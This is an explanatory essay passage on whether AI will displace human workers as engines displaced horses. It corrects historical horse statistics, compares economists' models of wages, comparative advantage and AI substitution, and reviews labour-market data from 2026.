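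The claim that the number of US horses fell 90 per cent between 1930 and 1950 is wrong. American farms had 18.9 million horses and mules in 1930 and 7.6 million in 1950, a fall of 60 per cent. Measured from the 1915 peak, the fall was 71 per cent by 1950 and did not reach 88 per cent until 1960. Even if the number had dropped to its 1960 level of 3.1 million by 1950, a 90 per cent fall would have required 31 million animals in 1930, more than the country had at any census. Horses kept off farms were by then too few to make up the difference.

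The decline was also fairly gradual. Farms lost between 4.5 and 6.3 million horses and mules in each decade from 1920 to 1960, only a little faster than they had gained them in the 1880s. Steam engines never replaced the farm horse, and petrol tractors did so only after years of redesign, so the decline was not the result of one steadily improving machine.

Jones's argument about thresholds holds up better when applied to one kind of work at a time. The number of American horses and mules off the farm fell by 89 per cent between 1910 and 1925, mostly after 1920. The coaches between Liverpool and Manchester disappeared even faster, most of them within about a year of the railway's opening. For horses as a whole, the change took more than forty years because engines reached the threshold at different times in different jobs.

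Jones's next example is chess, a single task. He writes that computers have gained about 50 Elo points a year since 1985. In the Elo rating system, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points. Jones says a grandmaster could expect to win 90 per cent of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90 per cent ten years later. A 90 per cent score corresponds to a lead of 382 points, so the computer would have to gain 764 points, which would take about fifteen years at 50 points a year. In ten years, the grandmaster's expected score would fall from 90 to 34 per cent. His dates don't fit a gain of 50 points a year, but the formula does produce the effect he describes, in which a constant gain in rating changes the results very little at first and then a great deal.

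Jones's last example is his own work. In 2024 he and other long-serving staff answered about 4,000 technical questions a month from new employees. That December, Anthropic's AI, Claude, became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later Jones was getting 80 per cent fewer questions, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month at what he estimates was a thousandth of his cost.

If his colleagues lost the same share of their questions as he did, people were now answering about 800 a month, while the monthly total had risen from 4,000 to nearly 31,000. Some of the increase may have come from extra hiring, but much of it was probably new demand because asking had become easy, and people answered none of the additional questions. Answering questions was only part of Jones's job, and the essay does not describe what happened to the rest. An office job, like a farm, involves many kinds of work,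 and AI may take over some of them years before others.

### Coal or horse?

In a March 2026 *Atlantic* article, which DeLong quotes and answers, the journalist Annie Lowrey asked individual workers, "Are you coal, or are you a horse?" She noted that a century after the 1915 peak, American farms had only about 700,000 horses and mules. Coal use, by contrast, rose with steam power. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient engines, which needed less coal for the same work, had increased the amount Britain burned, an effect known as the Jevons paradox.

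Suppose an engine burns 10 tons of coal to do 100 units of work, and a better one needs only 5. If the lower cost raises demand to 150 units, coal use falls to 7.5 tons. If it raises demand to 250, coal use rises to 12.5. When the coal needed for each unit halves, coal use rises only if the amount of work more than doubles. Likewise, if AI makes workers twice as productive, demand for them rises only if demand for what they produce more than doubles. DeLong thinks demand for programmers has risen in this way so far, since each improvement in their tools has led customers to want more software and more people who can produce it.

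Growing demand helps workers only if each unit of output still takes some human work. At Anthropic, demand for answers to questions grew several times over, but humans contributed nothing to most of the answers. DeLong therefore expects many occupations to look like coal in the short to medium run, but warns that any set of tasks could become horse-like later, as people's basic needs are met and better substitutes arrive. He notes that coal itself eventually gave way to oil.

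Lowrey answers that people can be both horses and coal, because AI will affect different workers differently. This is more realistic than treating everyone alike, but it leaves out what happens to the workers who are like the horses. DeLong considers that the harder problem. He writes that past economies found plenty of new work for people who left the land, but had trouble making sure that it paid decently and came with any security.

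### Three claims from one story

Clark, Grey and Russell all use horses to show that a wage can fall below subsistence. This requires only a machine that does the same work for less than the worker's upkeep. The fall could happen at any speed. If it took forty years, most people could retire before it reached them, and their children could train for something else.

Jones claims that the change can come suddenly, but a sudden change need not cause a lasting loss. The coach trade collapsed almost overnight while demand for horses elsewhere was rising. A sudden change does the most harm when other kinds of work are disappearing too, because workers must then find new work quickly while there is less of it.

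Lowenstein's claim that those whom machines replace may not survive depends on who controls food, land and income once the work is gone. Owners decided how many horses to breed and how long to feed them, and many American farmers let old horses live on after the animals' work no longer covered the cost of keeping them. People decide for themselves whether to have children, and they can own property and vote. Brynjolfsson and McAfee could therefore accept that demand for human labour might collapse as it did for horses, and still expect people to avoid what happened to the horses themselves.

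## Why economists say people are not horses, and the replies

Most economists do not expect demand for human labour to collapse as demand for horses did. Many base this view on comparative advantage, which a worker can have even if a machine is better at everything. In 2015 the economic historians Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth called it "nonsensical" to think machines could have this advantage in all activities. They expected most workers to still have useful tasks to do even if robots became much more capable. *Learning more from horse employment history* quotes the passage and disagrees with it.

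DeLong replied the same year in Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* that someone could just as easily have said a century earlier that most horses would still have useful tasks to perform. Horses did keep a comparative advantage in some work, as the ploughing and haulage example showed, but that work stopped covering their upkeep. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth partly allowed for this, since they thought the government might have to supplement some workers' wages.

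### The price of computing

Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, defends the argument from comparative advantage with a formula that also shows the argument's limits. A firm gives a task to a worker rather than an AI when w/L < c/A, where w is the wage, c is the price of a unit of computing, and L and A are the amounts of the task the worker and the AI can do. The highest wage the firm will pay is therefore c × L/A, the cost of having the AI do the same work.

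Suppose an AI-controlled robot costs $10 an hour and can clean 4 hotel rooms or draft 50 reports in that time, while a person can clean 2 rooms or draft 1 report. The robot cleans a room for $2.50, so a hotel will pay a person up to $5 an hour. Nobody will pay the person more than 20 cents an hour to draft reports. If the robot becomes twice as good at both jobs and still costs $10, the most a person can earn from cleaning falls to $2.50 an hour, even though the person's comparative advantage in cleaning has not changed.

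Hendrickson answers that the price of computing would rise as better AI made firms want more of it, and that cheaper labour would encourage firms to invent new tasks for people. In the example, the person can still earn $5 if the robot's price doubles to $20 an hour. But he concedes that keeping a comparative advantage would be little comfort to workers whose pay had fallen to subsistence.

Much therefore depends on whether computing stays scarce. The economics writer Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people could keep good jobs if AI faces limits that people do not, such as restrictions on the land and energy that data centres may use. Restrepo (2025) finds in *We Won't be Missed* that as computing expands, wages converge to the cost of the computing needed to do the same work. If computing becomes cheap, that wage could be very low. Tractors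 had no comparable limit, because Ford could build more whenever farmers wanted them and cut the price as he did so.

### Horses had one skill

In *AI, Labor, and the Parable of the Horse*, the economist John Horton thinks horses did badly because they were extremely specialised. They could only push and pull, so a better machine for pushing and pulling displaced nearly all of them. Most low-paid jobs mix physical, mental and emotional skills, and someone who can do one such job can usually do many others.

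Horton compares truck drivers with accountants. When he wrote, drivers of light trucks earned about $16 an hour. If they lost that work, they could move into customer service, construction or general maintenance, which paid as much or more and required little training. Horton likens the accountants to the horses because they earned $36 an hour and few other jobs at that level were open to them without substantial retraining.

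He adds that many truck drivers also sell goods, take stock and do simple repairs, so a self-driving truck would not do their whole job. Radiologists are a more recent example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them, because AI would read scans better within five or perhaps ten years. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, and radiologists are in greater demand than before. Besides reading scans, radiologists check them against patients' histories, decide which cases are urgent and sign the reports.

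But horses were versatile enough to survive the railway, moving from coaches to omnibuses, cabs and delivery carts. They ran out of other work once engines could power almost anything a horse could pull. Commonweal similarly replies that the analogy depends much more on how general the new machine is than on how closely people resemble horses. Versatile workers are safe only while they can move to some jobs that AI cannot do more cheaply. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that workers displaced by AI take about five weeks longer to find work and often end up in another job exposed to AI.

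### Barnett's model of wages

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, starts from a machine with no such gaps. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can replace people in every task, including physical work and any new tasks that appear later. His model is a standard one in economics:

Y = A × L^a × K^b

In the production function Y = A × L^a × K^b, Y is total output, A is the level of technology, L is labour and K is capital such as buildings, roads and machines. The exponents a and b are positive and sum to at most 1. In a competitive market the wage equals the marginal product of labour, which is a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b. Because a is less than 1, adding labour lowers the wage if nothing else changes.

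Barnett treats each AGI as extra labour. If a is two thirds and b is one third, and AGIs make the workforce a thousand times larger while capital and technology stay the same, the wage falls to a tenth of its original level. If capital also grows a thousandfold, the wage returns to its original level. Barnett thinks computers may multiply much faster than things like railways, but he also expects AGIs to speed up construction and invention, so wages could rise for many years.

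Barnett is more pessimistic about the long run because nobody can produce more land. If land has an exponent of 0.1, labour 0.6 and capital 0.3, a thousandfold increase in both labour and capital cuts the wage in half. Technology would have to double output to make up for this. He argues that technology cannot improve forever, since growth of only 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

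In an economy with only human workers, subsistence sets a floor under wages, because wages below it eventually reduce the number of workers. AGIs remove that floor because they can keep working for any wage that covers their energy and hardware, which may cost less than feeding a person. Barnett guesses that the chance of wages crashing below subsistence is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100, but these figures do not come from the model.

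### Imperfect substitutes

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, objects that Barnett's model makes AI a perfect substitute for human labour. A perfect substitute that could do the work of ten software engineers would also have to be able to do the work of ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. Even workers with and without degrees are not perfect substitutes for each other. Perfect substitutes have an infinite elasticity of substitution, but economists estimate the elasticity between high-skilled and low-skilled workers at just under 2, meaning that if one group's relative pay rises by 1 per cent, employers reduce its relative numbers by almost 2 per cent.

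When AI is much better than people at some tasks and only slightly better at others, more AI lets both specialise, and people can produce more. Tabarrok thinks horses did not benefit in this way because engines were about 100 times better at everything horses did. That claim is wrong for most of the period when tractors were spreading, because early tractors could plough but not weed between rows.

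A horse could also lose its work to a machine that was not a perfect substitute. In the ploughing example, the tractor outperformed the horse by more in one job than in the other, yet the horse stopped being worth its upkeep when the price of haulage fell. Tabarrok acknowledges the same danger for people, because AI could lower the price of what they make by more than it raises how much they can make. Barnett's result is therefore less certain if substitution is imperfect, but it is still possible.

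Tabarrok's better argument is that people can use new technology. Farmers still earn a living even though food has become much cheaper, because a farmer can drive a tractor and a horse cannot. But inventions such as the canal also made horses more productive. Tools protect workers only if they improve quickly enough compared with machines that need no workers.

### A race between two technologies

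A simple model in the discussion below *Learning more from horse employment history* shows how quickly those tools would have to improve. An economy can make the same goods in two ways, with people or by full automation:

Y = A_h × K_h^(1−α) × L^α + A_r × K_r

A_h is the productivity of work that involves people, and K_h is the capital those people use. A_r and K_r are the productivity of full automation and the capital it uses. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, measures how much labour matters when people do the work.

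Owners move capital to whichever use pays better, until both pay the same. In automated production each unit of capital earns A_r. As A_r rises, owners will only equip people who can match that return, so they spread less capital across the same number of workers. The capital behind each worker is proportional to (A_h/A_r)^(1/α), and the wage is proportional to A_h × (A_h/A_r)^((1−α)/α). The wage therefore grows at a rate of

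(growth of A_h − (1−α) × growth of A_r) / α

Wages fall unless A_h grows at least (1−α) times as fast as A_r. If α is two thirds, a common assumption, human work has to improve at least a third as fast as automation. If automation improves by 10 per cent a year and human work by 1.5 per cent, wages fall by about 2.75 per cent a year and halve in about 25 years. Human work would have to improve by about 3.3 per cent a year to keep wages from falling.

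In this example, people's tools keep getting better and everyone can keep a job, but pay falls because owners have a better use for their capital. The model's author guesses that the equivalent of A_h for horses changed little between 1910 and 1960, while engines improved greatly. Unlike horses, people can work on improving their own tools, and the author suggests that government policy could help. But the model has only one kind of good, so customers can't choose to buy things that people make better than machines.

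### Where the saved money goes

Brian Albrecht's essay for Economic Forces is about that decision. When AI makes something cheaper, customers have money left to spend on something else, which may need human workers. Albrecht argues that demand for human labour can disappear completely only if nothing people buy takes any human labour to produce. Even a cup of coffee contains the work of the barista, the roaster, the trucker, the farmer and whoever built the truck. Albrecht is using Leontief's input-output method, which counts the labour at every stage of production, to argue against Leontief's own conclusion.

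Suppose AI does all the work in 85 per cent of the economy. If at least 30 per cent of spending in the rest pays for human labour, in areas such as elder care, surgery and live performance, workers receive at least 4.5 per cent of all spending (0.15 × 0.30). Albrecht points out that a smaller share of a much larger economy need not mean less pay.

However, the economy would have to be much larger. If workers receive 60 per cent of income today, output must grow about thirteenfold (0.60/0.045) before 4.5 per cent of it equals their present total pay. That would take 88 years at 3 per cent annual growth, or 27 years at 10 per cent. If AI cut the labour share to 4.5 per cent sooner than that, total pay would fall below today's level until output caught up.

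Demand for horse labour also did not have to fall to zero for most horses to lose their work. American farms still had 3.1 million horses and mules in 1960, so some spending still went to horse labour. Most horses had already been displaced by then, because their work had become worth less than the cost of their upkeep. Albrecht's bound rules out the complete disappearance of paid work, but it allows most people's wages to fall below subsistence.

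His evidence about spending better supports the optimists. In the United States, workers receive 67 per cent of the value added in the industries that buy the most software, compared with 55 per cent in those that buy the least. Richer people also tend to spend more on services. In an experiment he cites, making an artwork exclusive raised its value by 44 per cent if a person had made it and by 21 per cent if an AI had. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas similarly expects a growing "relational sector", in which customers pay partly because a human provides the service.

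In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell shows that even a weak preference for human work could lead people to spend most of their money on it. In his example, a person's satisfaction is 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)), where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1. If L stays at 1, human services take 9 per cent of spending when K is 1, 52 per cent when K is 5 and 99 per cent when K is 10. The share rises because people tire of having more of the same goods while human time stays scarce.

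Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to fall towards zero, because machines will make new kinds of goods. Original Coca-Cola had over half of American soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth today, although many people still like it, because companies kept inventing other drinks. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their money on songs, but people bought cars and smartphones instead. Human services also take up customers' time, so even a free concert could lose its audience if machine-made entertainment were good enough.

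Albrecht replies that new products would have to draw spending away from every kind of human work at once. But wages could fall sharply well before that happened. Trammell cites research showing that richer Americans spend a larger fraction of their money on labour-intensive goods, yet the national labour share has fallen as companies found new uses for capital. This weakens the case for relying on people's tastes, although he takes no position on whether wages would fall in absolute terms. He also notes that a few star entertainers could collect much of any remaining labour income.

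People who own the machines would still have income if wages collapsed. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to become much better off through income from investments. But this income helps only people who have investments, and they need not spend it on the labour of people who have none.

### Jobs and pay so far

*'Humans could go the way of horses'* (Edwards, 2026) reports a January 2026 forecast by Goldman Sachs, whose analysts estimated that AI could automate 25 per cent of American working hours but would displace only 6 to 7 per cent of jobs. They expected unemployment to rise by about 0.6 percentage points at its peak, or about a million people. They based the number of lost jobs on what had happened after earlier gains in productivity, so they assumed that AI would affect workers much as past technology did. People who use the horse analogy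 dispute that assumption, so the forecast cannot be used to show that the analogy is wrong.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers* that by October Goldman was estimating that AI would displace up to 9 per cent of workers. The bank also found that companies tend to automate during recessions. In 25 occupations that earlier technology had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4 per cent over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose.

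The expected wave of layoffs did not come in 2026. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the four-week average of new claims for unemployment benefits was 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest on record. But hiring was weak, and *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that total payrolls fell by 6,000 in November.

Goldman counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. By comparison, employers nationwide laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026. The count leaves out jobs that companies never filled. Goldman also estimated that building data centres had added 319,000 construction jobs compared with the normal trend, but that work ends when the buildings are finished.

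Young workers seem to have done worse. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, describes an August 2026 Stanford study in which employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 per cent below the expected level. However, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Bottom Rung* describes research that compared the same industries in different American states. Where exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher, output was about 7 per cent higher and employment about 4 per cent higher. Both findings can be true if companies are growing while hiring fewer beginners.

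Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* advises caution with all such results. Companies may have overhired in exposed occupations during the pandemic, for example, and earlier technologies took years or decades to affect economic statistics. Only a quarter of American workplaces were using AI by late 2026.

These figures show which jobs AI is already changing, but not how close it is to doing the rest more cheaply than people. In 1910, five years before the peak, American farms had more horses and mules than at any earlier census. Losses in a few occupations are also hard to interpret. The coach trade collapsed in the 1830s, but horse transport then grew for decades. When American towns lost their horses in the 1910s, a general decline was beginning.

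Horse prices would have helped to tell the two apart. Horses were getting more expensive in Britain around 1870, when they were still in demand for other work, but their real price in the United States fell by more than half in the ten years after 1915. The equivalent for people is pay in the jobs that displaced workers can move into. If that pay rises, AI is affecting workers more like the railway affected horses, and if it falls for a long time, more like the tractor did. American wages were growing by about 3.5 per cent a year in late 2026, which Goldman called subdued, but an average for all workers cannot show which is happening.
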